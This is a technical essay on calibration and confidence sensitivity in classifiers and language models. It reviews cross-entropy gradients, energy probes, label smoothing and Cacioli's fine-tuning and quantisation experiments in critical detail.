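The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's predicted probability minus the target. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and the text continues with "Canberra", the gradient is −0.3 and training raises the logit for "Canberra". If the text continues with "Sydney", the gradient is 0.7 and training lowers that logit. When "Canberra" follows seven times in ten, the average gradient is zero (0.7 × −0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0). At an overconfident probability of 0.95, the average is 0.25, so training lowers the probability.

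The pushes can cancel only if similar contexts have different continuations. When a network sees an example many times with the same label, p − 1 never reaches zero, so the logit keeps growing. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) describe this effect in image classifiers in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises its probability, so a network can lower its loss on images it already classifies correctly just by enlarging its logits. In their network, the logits grew throughout training for familiar kinds of image and for kinds it had never seen. A proper loss can therefore still produce overconfidence in a network that has memorised its training data.

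Replacing cross-entropy with squared error, called the Brier score when used to grade forecasts, still gives a proper loss. The average squared error here is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 2(p − q), so it is also lowest at p = q.

### From low loss to calibration

Real networks never reach the lowest possible loss, so showing that they will be calibrated takes a further argument. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when relabelling its outputs cannot lower its expected loss. Suppose events that a network predicts with 70% probability happen only 60% of the time. Its average loss on them is 0.696, and changing every "70%" to "60%" would reduce that to 0.673. A large network could make this correction with a few extra layers or a small change to its weights, so a well-trained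 one has probably already made it.

The reduction in loss has to carry over to new data, though. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that earlier image classifiers were badly calibrated because developers trained them to fit small datasets almost perfectly, to the point where a lower training loss no longer meant a lower loss on new images. Language models train on so much text that their training loss stays close to their loss on new text.

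A model also has to be flexible enough to make the correction. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression, a simple model that fits an S-shaped curve, is not. One class of points is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot match those steps, so the logistic regression with the lowest cross-entropy is miscalibrated. A constant prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

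The logistic model is still the more useful of the two. All its errors fall in the overlap, where its confidence is lowest, so its AUROC2 is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for the constant.

### Why calibration doesn't bring sensitivity

Suppose one calibrated model reports 70% confidence on every question, like model A in Cacioli's example, while another reports 90% on half the questions and 50% on the rest. Both are right 70% of the time, and the second has an AUROC2 of 0.74. If we score their confidence with cross-entropy against whether each answer was right, the average loss is 0.61 for the first model and 0.51 for the second. The difference, 0.10, is the second model's meta-I in natural-log units, so this loss rewards information about correctness.

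But to become the second model, the first would need information about which questions are hard for it, and its weights and training data may not contain that information. Training can easily fix miscalibration with one correction that applies to thousands of questions, while improving sensitivity requires new information about each question.

Pretraining, however, scores the model's prediction of the next token, not whether an answer is right. These are the same when the text is accurate and the answer is a single token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice exam, but most answers can be phrased in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability of one answer, so the probability of any single wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence in Paris.

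### From tokens to whole answers

The relabelling argument can be extended to whole pieces of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider the set of all texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. Let δ be the difference between how often the model's own output falls in this set and how often the training text does. Now multiply the probability of every text in the set by a factor s, and rescale so that all probabilities still add up to 1. The loss changes, and its slope at s = 1 is

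share of the model's output in the set − share of training text in the set.

This is again the predicted probability minus the actual one, but for a set of texts, and δ is its absolute value. If the set makes up 70% of the model's output but only 60% of the training text, reducing s lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that any model flexible enough to approximate this rescaling should end pretraining with a small δ. A small δ is a weak condition because it measures calibration at only one threshold. A model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability also has a δ of zero.

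Calibration in this sense does not make a model truthful. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a calibrated model must sometimes make up facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In the newer paper's example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but it would then no longer match the distribution of its training text.

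The model may still have a usable confidence signal when it makes these errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked certain, but comparing them would have shown that the model was guessing.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether this kind of agreement is calibrated. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The model's confidence was the share of responses in the largest group, and they marked the model correct if that group matched the reference answer. They call a model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy.

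Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why base models might do this without being trained to. As before, a model that is 70% confident in its main answer on questions where it is right 60% of the time could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer a little less likely. But it writes one token at a time, so it would have to begin the adjustment with the first token, before it has settled on a wording. It can do that only if it can already predict how likely it is to give each answer. The theory therefore predicts that models will be calibrated on questions they can answer directly, but not on those they have to reason through.

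Nakkiran and colleagues have proved that calibration is equivalent to having no such correction left to make. They have only partial proofs that pretraining actually finds these corrections, so the experiments carry much of the weight. They ran over 650 evaluations on two sets of math problems and two of factual questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. (Many models that had gone through further training after pretraining were overconfident.)

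When base models reasoned step by step on math problems, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 responses. For example, if 20 responses agree on the right answer and the other 30 give various wrong ones, the confidence is 40%.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by adding a small set of trainable weights to five base models. They trained these weights to produce the final answer immediately, with the same probabilities as the original model. The worse the weights did at this, the worse the original model's calibration tended to be. They did worst when the original model reasoned step by step, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

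This is good evidence that cross-entropy on tokens can produce calibrated confidence in whole answers. However, the theory covers only questions like those in the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on a test built around common misconceptions. They also measure calibration error rather than AUROC2, so a model with the same confidence on every question could pass their test.

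Calibration gets worse as outputs get longer. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's loss per token on human-written text with the entropy per token of its own output, which is the average loss it would have if its probabilities were right. The two should match, but the entropy rose as the models wrote up to 1,024 tokens, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. The cause is that a model is trained to continue real text but in use continues its own, and small errors in that text make the next token harder to predict.

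Larger models barely improved on this for Wikipedia passages and stories, although they did improve for computer code. Cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data at the rate Cao and colleagues consider typical of text. Even in principle, a low loss doesn't rule out the problem. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a worst-case bound from 2020 in which the possible error per token grows at least as fast as the square root of the output's length, however small the model's error on each step. A low mean token log-probability on a long answer may therefore reflect drift in the writing as well as doubt about the answer.

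### A probe that reads the whole network

Cacioli's two studies of cross-entropy concern predictive coding networks. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network compares this prediction with the actual activity. The network's energy is half the mean squared prediction error for each layer, summed across layers, plus the cross-entropy at the output. Before giving an answer, the network can adjust its internal activity to reduce this energy, a process called settling.

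Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, studied a probe that derives confidence from the network's energy. For an image with ten possible labels, the probe fixes the output at "cat", lets the rest of the network settle, and records the energy. It then does the same for "dog" and the other eight labels. The label with the lowest energy is the probe's answer, and the gap to the second-lowest energy is its confidence. If "cat" gives 24.1, "dog" gives 24.6, and every other label gives a higher energy, the probe answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.5.

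This looked promising because the energy depends on every layer, while softmax reads only the last one. Cacioli hoped that such a probe would be harder to distort by training the output layer. The study instead argues that the probe mostly recovers the softmax signal in a noisier form:

energy for label k ≈ −log p(k) + R(k) + C,

where p(k) is the ordinary softmax probability, R(k) is a residual from the lower layers, and C is the same for every label. The confidence is the difference between two energies, so C drops out:

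confidence ≈ [log p(best) − log p(second)] + [R(second) − R(best)].

The information about log p(k) comes from the layer just below the output, because the cross-entropy term in the energy has the same value for every label once the probe fixes the output at a perfect "cat" or a perfect "dog". The network is trained to predict that layer's activity from the correct label, so for a photograph of a cat, the prediction from "cat" should fit the activity well and the prediction from "dog" should fit it badly. Cacioli assumes that this misfit behaves like a negative log-probability. Nothing in training makes the residual from this approximation larger or smaller for right answers than for wrong ones, so it should act as noise and make the probe somewhat worse than softmax.

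The argument depends on five assumptions: cross-entropy at the output, an output held fixed while the network settles, very little movement during settling, fixed top-down predictions, and a good match between those predictions and the network's bottom-up activity. It relies heavily on the last assumption, as Cacioli acknowledges. The result is an approximation, so it doesn't prove that the probe can never beat softmax.

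Cacioli tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network of 2.1 million parameters and one random seed. Settling changed almost nothing, lowering the energy from 25.09 to 25.07. After 25 passes through the data, AUROC2 was 0.766 for the probe and 0.871 for softmax. The gap was 0.155 after five passes, 0.066 after ten and 0.105 after 25, so longer training didn't close it. Adding random noise while the network settled made the probe worse, and with enough noise it fell to chance. The probe came closest to softmax on an ordinary network with a separately trained set of top-down predictions, where it scored 0.767 against softmax's 0.777.

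In another comparison, Cacioli trained an ordinary network with the same cross-entropy loss and number of passes as the predictive coding network. Its softmax AUROC2 was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Changing the learning procedure while keeping the loss had no consistent effect, although a single seed isn't enough to rule out a small one.

### Removing cross-entropy

The second study tested what happens without the first of the five assumptions. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analyses in advance and trained networks in three ways, with ten seeds each. One group kept cross-entropy at the output, and another used squared error there instead. The third used bidirectional predictive coding, in which prediction errors run both up and down the network and no cross-entropy appears anywhere. These are the averages on 1,280 test images, where the logit norm is the overall size of an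 image's ten logits:

| Training | Softmax accuracy | Probe accuracy | Softmax AUROC2 | Probe AUROC2 | Probe minus softmax | Logit norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.5% | 69.2% | 0.842 | 0.760 | −0.082 | 11.52 |
| Squared error | 79.0% | 71.1% | 0.836 | 0.799 | −0.037 | 0.78 |
| Bidirectional | 77.4% | 77.6% | 0.824 | 0.832 | +0.008 | 0.78 |

Training with squared error instead of cross-entropy cut the probe's disadvantage by 54%, and the disadvantage shrank in all ten seeds. With bidirectional training, the probe was slightly ahead in all ten seeds. Cacioli concludes that the probe's disadvantage depends heavily on cross-entropy.

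The bidirectional networks were also meant to test whether richer settling helps a probe. Cacioli expected their internal activity to move much more during settling, and had set a threshold of ten times the movement in the standard networks, but the ratio was about 1.6. The result therefore doesn't show whether richer settling helps, and Cacioli treats these networks only as a further case of training without cross-entropy.

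The probe and softmax nearly agree in those networks for a simpler reason. More than 99% of the energy came from the bottom-up errors. Suppose the probe fixes the output at label k and the network's ordinary output is a list of logits z. If the lower layers hardly move, the squared error at the top is |z|² − 2z(k) + 1. Subtracting the lowest error across labels from the second lowest leaves 2 × [z(best) − z(second)]. The probe is then a nearly direct reading of the logits, so its accuracy and AUROC2 should be close to those of softmax.

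Differences in accuracy complicate all three comparisons. The study scores each readout on its own answers, and in the cross-entropy networks the probe got 69.2% of the images right while softmax got 78.5%. The two AUROC2 values are therefore based on different sets of errors. Since AUROC2 can change with accuracy, part of the gap may come from the probe being a worse classifier. The gap vanished in the one condition where the two accuracies were almost equal.

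### What the temperature test measured

Cacioli proposed that the gap arises because large logits give softmax an advantage over the probe. Cross-entropy produced logits about 15 times as large as those from the other two methods (last column of the table), as its gradient would suggest, because no finite logit gives an output that reaches the target of exactly 1. With squared error, an output of 1 matches the target, and raising it further would not reduce the loss.

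To test this, Cacioli divided the logits of the trained cross-entropy networks by a constant, the temperature, without retraining them. At a temperature of about 15, the logits were as small as those from squared-error training. Softmax AUROC2 fell from 0.841 to 0.789, and the gap to the probe fell from 0.080 to 0.027. Cacioli attributes the 66% of the gap that disappeared to logit scale, and the remaining 34% to a real advantage in how cross-entropy networks rank their answers. The test was not in the registered plan, and Cacioli labels it post hoc.

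Temperature can change which of two images has the higher softmax confidence, even though dividing every logit by 15 leaves their order unchanged. This is because the study measured confidence as the difference between the two highest *probabilities*, which also depends on the other eight logits. Suppose one image has logits of 5 and 3 for its top two labels and −5 for the rest, while another has 6 for its top label and 3 for all the others. At a temperature of 1, the differences in probability are 0.76 and 0.66, so the first image has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 30, they are 0.0084 and 0.0104, so the second image does.

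As the temperature rises, the difference in probability becomes proportional to the difference between the top two logits, which is 2 for the first image and 3 for the second. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) treats the probability difference and the logit difference as separate readouts, and notes that temperature does not change the ranking by logit difference. Raising the temperature in Cacioli's test therefore gradually shifts the readout from the probability difference to the logit difference. AUROC2 levelled off at about 0.784, which must be close to the value for the logit difference.

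The 66% is therefore mostly the difference between two ways of reading the *same* trained network, not an effect of training with cross-entropy. Under the reduction, the probe approximates log p(best) − log p(second), which equals the difference between the top two logits because both probabilities have the same denominator. Cacioli assumes that this log difference ranks images in the same order as the ordinary difference in probability, but with ten classes it doesn't, as the example with two images shows. The probe is only about 0.02 worse than the log difference (0.761 against 0.784), which fits the reduction better than the original gap of 0.08 did.

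The remaining 34% compares softmax with the probe inside the cross-entropy networks, so it isn't evidence for cross-entropy over squared error either. At the same logit size, the squared-error networks score higher than the cross-entropy networks, 0.836 against 0.789. Cacioli attributes the supposed ranking advantage to cross-entropy being a proper scoring rule, but squared error is one too.

Softmax AUROC2 was nearly the same after training with either loss (0.836 and 0.842), which may be because the readout estimates the same quantity in both networks. A network that minimises squared error against targets of 0 and 1 learns outputs that approximate the class probabilities. Applying softmax to such small numbers barely changes their ranking, so the readout is roughly the difference between two probabilities. In a cross-entropy network, softmax at a temperature of 1 also gives this difference.

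### How much depends on the loss

The loss does seem to affect the gap. Cacioli changed only the loss between the first two groups, matched the seeds, and saw the gap shrink every time, though the registered plan listed this comparison as exploratory. The gap shrank mainly because probe AUROC2 rose by 0.039 when squared error replaced cross-entropy, while softmax AUROC2 fell by only 0.006. That doesn't fit well with the idea that cross-entropy had been inflating the softmax score, and the study doesn't establish why the probe improved.

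Softmax is the readout that matters for language models, because token probabilities are softmax outputs and nobody reads confidence from a transformer by fixing each possible answer and letting the network settle. The softmax readout hardly changed between the two losses, so someone using these classifiers to decide which labels to trust would have noticed little difference. The paper describes its finding as "an empirical pattern rather than a confirmed causal mechanism", which is much weaker than the later statement that training objectives are the primary determinant of readout quality. The networks also had only four layers and ten possible outputs, and they saw the same images 25 times. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens and trains on far more varied data, so even a large effect here might not carry over.

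### Same loss, different targets

Changing the targets can damage a confidence signal more than changing the loss can. Label smoothing, a common technique in image classification, keeps cross-entropy but softens its targets. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target for the correct class drops from 1 to 0.91, and each of the others rises from 0 to 0.01. Developers use label smoothing because it often improves accuracy, and it can improve calibration by reducing overconfidence.

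Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained much larger networks than Cacioli's, varying only the strength of the smoothing. They used ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes, and a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. On both, smoothing made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stronger smoothing made it worse still. To keep errors to at most 1% of accepted answers on ImageNet, a user would have had to reject nearly all of the smoothed networks' answers. The smoothed networks made slightly fewer errors when no answers were rejected, so lower accuracy can't explain this result.

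The gradient shows how this can happen. Smoothing with strength α over K classes adds α(y − 1/K) to the gradient of each logit. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the extra term for the predicted class's logit is 0.09 when the prediction is right (y = 1), which pushes the logit down, and −0.01 when it is wrong (y = 0), which pushes it slightly up. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence most where the network is likely to be right. This uneven push distorts the ranking of answers because real networks fit some images better than others. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would still rank its answers correctly.

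This is better evidence than the energy-probe study that a training objective can change sensitivity, because the effect is large and concerns the readout people use. It also shows that an objective can improve accuracy, and perhaps calibration, while making sensitivity worse.

The damage is at least partly reversible without retraining. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that the confidence of some very accurate ones was a remarkably poor guide to which answers were wrong. For one of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, the error rate on the remaining images stayed above 2% however many low-confidence images were rejected. Cattelan and Silva then centred each image's logits, divided them by their overall size, and used the largest one as the confidence. With this measure, the same network reached a 2% error rate while answering 55% of the images. Differences among the 84 classifiers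 in how well they could select their reliable answers then came almost entirely from differences in accuracy. Xia and colleagues found that many of the poor performers in such comparisons had been trained with label smoothing, and that dividing by the size of the logits also repaired the confidence of smoothed networks they had trained themselves. The logits still held information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the highest softmax probability no longer showed it.

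## Does fine-tuning on correct answers make confidence more informative?

A simple approach to fine-tuning is to train a model on questions it already answers correctly, using those answers. This raises the probability it assigns to right answers, so if its confidence in wrong answers doesn't change, right and wrong answers should become easier to tell apart. Cacioli tested this idea in the April 2026 study of quantisation, one of the papers cited for the claim that training objectives determine confidence quality.

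### A treatment for the weakest subject

The plan came from the March study of four open models, where the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had its lowest M-ratio in science and technology. Cacioli reasoned that if a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct in one subject, training on that subject should help more than training on all subjects.

Cacioli fine-tuned the Llama model on 651 question-answer pairs drawn from science questions the model had answered correctly. He used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. At the rank Cacioli chose, 16, the thin matrices for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The training run was short, with about 120 updates over three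 passes through the examples in batches of 16.

Three more fine-tuned models served as comparisons. One was trained on 651 pairs from across all subjects, and another on 651 pairs from geography, the subject with the highest M-ratio in March. The third was trained on the science pairs again, but at half the learning rate, so each update changed the model less. Cacioli had chosen supervised fine-tuning after a pilot in which it gave a better meta-d' than two alternatives. One of these was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

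The test set was 3,000 new trivia questions, 616 of them on science. Each model answered at a temperature of 1, and Cacioli measured confidence by mean token log-probability. Before training, Cacioli registered four predictions. Three were that the science-trained model would have a higher meta-d' on science questions than each of the untrained, all-subject and geography-trained models. The fourth was that its meta-d' on history, arts and geography questions would stay within 0.17 of the untrained model's.

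### The gap doubled and meta-d' did not rise

These are the results for the science questions. The gap is the average log-probability of right answers minus that of wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap | d' | meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.6% | 0.076 | 0.461 | 0.663 | 1.436 |
| Trained on science | 67.4% | 0.152 | 0.596 | 0.544 | 0.912 |
| Trained on all subjects | 67.9% | 0.123 | 0.447 | 0.585 | 1.309 |
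| Trained on geography | 67.2% | 0.133 | 0.616 | 0.406 | 0.659 |
| Trained on science, half learning rate | 68.7% | 0.091 | 0.384 | 0.626 | 1.631 |

Training on science doubled the gap, as Cacioli intended, but meta-d' fell by 0.119. The science-trained model's meta-d' was 0.041 below the all-subject model's and 0.138 above the geography-trained model's. None of these differences was statistically significant. The prediction about the other three subjects failed too. Accuracy across all 3,000 questions fell from 67.6% to 65.8%, but stayed at 67.6% when the learning rate was halved.

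Most of the widening had little to do with science. Training on geography raised the science gap by 0.057, three quarters as much as training on science did. Training on science raised the geography gap from 0.106 to 0.156, while training on geography raised it only to 0.115. The model seems to have learned from these examples something general about how it writes answers.

The fall in meta-d' probably doesn't mean the model's confidence got worse either. In this analysis, as in the March study, d' and meta-d' both measure how far apart the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers are, but at different cutoffs. Training raised d' and lowered meta-d' by similar amounts, so their average barely changed (0.56 before and 0.57 after). The simplest reading is that the model's confidence separated right from wrong science answers about as well after training as before.

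### Why a doubled gap need not help

It may seem odd that the average right answer could move twice as far from the average wrong answer without the two becoming easier to tell apart. But the gap describes only the averages, whereas AUROC2 depends on how much the two sets of values overlap. If both sets follow normal curves of the same width,

AUROC2 = Φ(gap / (spread × √2)),

where the spread is the standard deviation of each curve and Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. With a gap of 0.076 and a spread of 0.15, AUROC2 is 0.64. If training doubles the gap and leaves the spread alone, AUROC2 rises to 0.76. If the spread doubles too, to 0.30, it stays at 0.64.

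These spreads are illustrative, but the untrained model's actual AUROC2 on science questions was 0.643, which implies a spread close to 0.15.

Shorter answers could widen the gap and the spread together. Suppose a model answers in four tokens, two of which carry the answer while the other two are padding with a log-probability near zero. If the two informative tokens average −0.15 when the answer is right and −0.30 when it is wrong, the means over all four tokens are −0.075 and −0.15, a gap of 0.075. If fine-tuning then teaches the model to leave out the padding, the means become −0.15 and −0.30, and the gap doubles to 0.15. Every answer's value doubles, so their order stays the same and so does AUROC2. This is only a guess, because Cacioli doesn't report answer lengths, but it would explain why the gap widened in subjects that the training didn't cover.

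A few extreme values could also widen the gap. The science-trained model gave about 201 wrong answers to the science questions. If the log-probabilities of ten of them each fell by 1.5, the average for wrong answers would drop by about 0.075, which is nearly the whole increase in the gap. If those ten were already below every right answer, AUROC2 would not change.

Cacioli also concludes that a shift in average confidence improves sensitivity only if it reduces the overlap between confidence on right and wrong answers. This seems right, and it applies to any study that judges confidence by comparing those averages.

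### The missing AUROC2

AUROC2 would show whether the overlap changed, but Cacioli reports it only for the untrained model, so for the trained model it can only be roughly estimated. If the curves are normal and equally wide, any AUROC2 corresponds to a separation between them in standard deviations, which can be compared with d' and meta-d'. Cacioli reports all three measures for the untrained model in eight cases (four subjects, each in two number formats), and in every case the separation implied by AUROC2 lies between d' and meta-d'.

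If the science-trained model follows the same pattern, its separation is between 0.544 and 0.596, which would put its AUROC2 at 0.65 or 0.66. The untrained model's is 0.643. With 616 questions, AUROC2 is accurate only to within about 0.045, so a rise this small would be indistinguishable from no change. Cacioli has released the answer-by-answer data, so anyone could calculate the actual figure.

### Did the number format cause the failure?

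Cacioli blames the result on a mismatch between the diagnosis and the test, which stored the model's weights at different levels of numerical precision. The March study had used a quantised model, whose weights are stored less precisely to save memory. Its format, Q5_K_M, takes up about 5.7 bits per weight for this model. The April test used f16, with 16 bits per weight, because the software that merged the LoRA corrections into the model couldn't produce Q5_K_M files.

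After seeing the null results, Cacioli ran the untrained model on the same 3,000 questions in both formats. The table below also includes the M-ratios Cacioli reported in March for an earlier set of trivia questions.

| Subject | M-ratio, March, Q5_K_M | M-ratio, April, Q5_K_M | M-ratio, April, f16 | AUROC2, April, Q5_K_M | AUROC2, April, f16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.788 | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |
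| Geography | 1.198 | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| History | 0.962 | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Arts | 1.130 | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |

Between the two April formats, arts went from the lowest M-ratio to the highest, while the subjects' AUROC2 ranking stayed the same. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 for M-ratio and 1.00 for AUROC2, though the printed ranks give −0.20 for M-ratio. Cacioli concludes that because M-ratio divides by d', and quantisation changes d' by different amounts in different subjects, quantisation reorders the M-ratios. Science already had a high M-ratio at f16, so on this account the training targeted a subject that didn't need it.

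The March column is hard to reconcile with that account. It uses the same model and format as the first April column, yet science has the lowest M-ratio in one and the highest in the other. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.40, so changing the questions altered the ranking at least as much as changing the format did. Cacioli writes that arts was the worst-monitored subject at Q5_K_M in both samples, but in March it had the second-highest M-ratio.

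Random error is a simpler explanation. The March study found no significant difference between any two subjects for this model, so there was little evidence that science was its weak spot. In April, d' was low enough that small errors could change the M-ratio a lot, as Cacioli acknowledges. The models also sampled their answers at random, so two runs in the same format would have given somewhat different M-ratios. Without a repeat run in the same format, we can't tell how much of the change between formats came from the format.

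The agreement in AUROC2 is more believable, but it is weaker than a correlation of 1.00 suggests. Two unrelated rankings of four subjects match exactly by chance one time in 24. At f16, arts, history and geography are within 0.012 of each other, which is less than the sampling error, so another set of questions could easily reorder them.

The two studies also differ in the model's overall results. In March, its AUROC2 over all its trivia answers was 0.838, far above any of the April values, and it answered 54.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.6% for the f16 version in April. Both studies used trivia questions from the same collection and the same temperature, so a difference this large suggests that something besides the format changed, such as the prompt or the scoring.

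AUROC2 also gives a more direct reason to doubt that the mismatch explains the failure. Science had the lowest AUROC2 in both formats, so, as Cacioli notes, a diagnosis based on AUROC2 would have led to training on science whichever format was used. The experiment did train on science. By the measure Cacioli now recommends, it therefore chose the right subject, which had plenty of room to improve, yet the estimates above suggest that the training made little difference. The high M-ratio in science is not evidence to the contrary, given the ratio's defect on open-ended questions.

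### How large a gain could the study have missed?

A failure to find an improvement is informative only if the study would probably have detected one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in meta-d' between the science-trained and all-subject models runs from −0.460 to 0.422. The comparison with the untrained model used the same 616 questions, so its uncertainty should be similar. An interval of that width around its difference of −0.119 would run from about −0.54 to 0.34.

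The upper end, 0.34, is twice the margin Cacioli chose for a negligible change. If the true gain were that large, AUROC2 would rise from 0.64 to about 0.73. Anyone using the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would notice the difference. The gain would have been significant only if meta-d' had risen from 0.66 to nearly 1.1. A smaller gain could have been real and useful, and the study would still have reported a null result.

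The prediction about the other subjects could not have been confirmed, because a 90% interval had to fit between −0.17 and 0.17, a range 0.34 wide, and the narrowest of the three intervals was 0.60 wide. The estimates also moved erratically. In history, which the science training did not target, meta-d' nearly doubled, from 0.339 to 0.662, while in arts it fell from 0.862 to 0.588. Averaged over the four subjects, it was 0.60 before training and 0.59 after.

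Cacioli calculated these intervals by resampling the test questions, so they don't reflect how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training. The study also covers only one model, with eight billion parameters, because Cacioli cancelled a planned replication on Mistral 7B after the null result.

Cacioli's experiment also has a problem with its measure, meta-d'. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), which appeared two months before the experiment, describes meta-d' as inapplicable to open-domain questions, and Cacioli reached a similar view in July. That month, a copy of the quantisation paper on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and papers, still had Cacioli's April abstract, which includes the meta-d' result. The problem matters more here for the M-ratios, which Cacioli used to choose the subject and explain the failure, than for meta-d' itself,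 which still roughly tracks the separation between right and wrong answers.

A more basic limitation of the experiment as evidence about training objectives is that all four fine-tuned models learned from correct answers under the same loss. They differed in question subject and learning rate. Only the pilot compared different objectives, and Cacioli used it to choose a method rather than to test a hypothesis. On a personal website, Cacioli describes the study as an attempt at targeted training that instead led to the discovery that M-ratio depends on format, a description that fits the experiment better than the later citation does.

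### Learning from questions the model gets wrong

Training only on correct answers seems unlikely to make confidence much more informative. If the model gives a correct answer token a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy gradient (predicted probability minus target) is only −0.1, which raises the model's confidence slightly. All 651 examples have this upward effect, and none includes a question on which the model's confidence was misplaced. The model could fit them all by assigning a higher probability to whatever it was already going to write.

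Training has a different effect when the model gets a question wrong. Suppose the model has to label news articles by topic, and it gives "Business" a probability of 0.9 when the correct label is "World". The gradient for "Business" is then 0.9, so training pushes its probability down strongly. Over many articles, the model can learn which kinds of story it tends to mislabel, and either label them correctly or become less confident in its labels for them.

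Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on data that included such questions. They used 35,000 examples from several benchmarks and again trained with cross-entropy loss. On four tasks with a fixed set of labels, they trained on the correct label for every question, whether or not the model already knew it. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the permitted labels.

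For math problems and trivia, which have free-text answers, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The training data for these tasks included both right and wrong answers, each paired with the correct "Yes" or "No".

AUROC2 rose on all seven of their tests:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC2 before | AUROC2 after |
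|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 84.4% | 89.3% | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| Common-sense questions | 78.2% | 83.5% | 0.803 | 0.847 |
| News topics | 85.6% | 90.4% | 0.750 | 0.842 |
| Sentence completion | 79.6% | 91.3% | 0.809 | 0.898 |
| School math problems | 92.5% | 94.6% | 0.773 | 0.897 |
| Trivia | 54.2% | 52.5% | 0.829 | 0.908 |
| Trivia with documents | 72.7% | 72.3% | 0.863 | 0.924 |

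The average rose from 0.806 to 0.879, so supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy can coincide with more informative confidence. The first four rows are closest to Cacioli's experiment because their targets were ordinary answers. But accuracy on those tasks rose by 5 to 12 points, so part of the gain may come from the model no longer making certain mistakes, as with the two Gemma models.

Better answers can't explain the 0.06 to 0.08 rise in AUROC2 on the trivia tasks, since accuracy fell slightly. But for those tasks, the model was trained on the judgement that the test measured, which is closer to fine-tuning on confidence values, as Steyvers, Belem and Smyth did with GPT-4.1-mini, than to fine-tuning on correct answers. Xie and colleagues ran no shuffled-target control, so training on the question format alone may have raised AUROC2.

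The improvement had some practical value. Xie and colleagues built a system that answers trivia questions from memory and looks up documents only when its confidence is low. Looking up documents for 21.5% of the questions raised the original model's accuracy by 7.9 points, while looking them up for 19.4% raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 8.3 points. The difference is modest, and may be partly because documents helped the fine-tuned model slightly more overall. Always using them raised its accuracy by 19.8 points, compared with 17.8 for the original.

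The contrast with Cacioli's null result fits the idea that a model needs to be trained on its own mistakes, but doesn't establish it, because the two studies used different models and readouts. Xie and colleagues also trained their model on about 51,000 examples, counting repeats, while Cacioli used about 2,000. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one model on equal numbers of questions and compare their AUROC2 at similar accuracy. One copy would be trained only on questions the original model had answered correctly, and the other on a representative mixture of questions it had answered correctly and incorrectly.

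## What do instruction tuning and reinforcement learning do to confidence?

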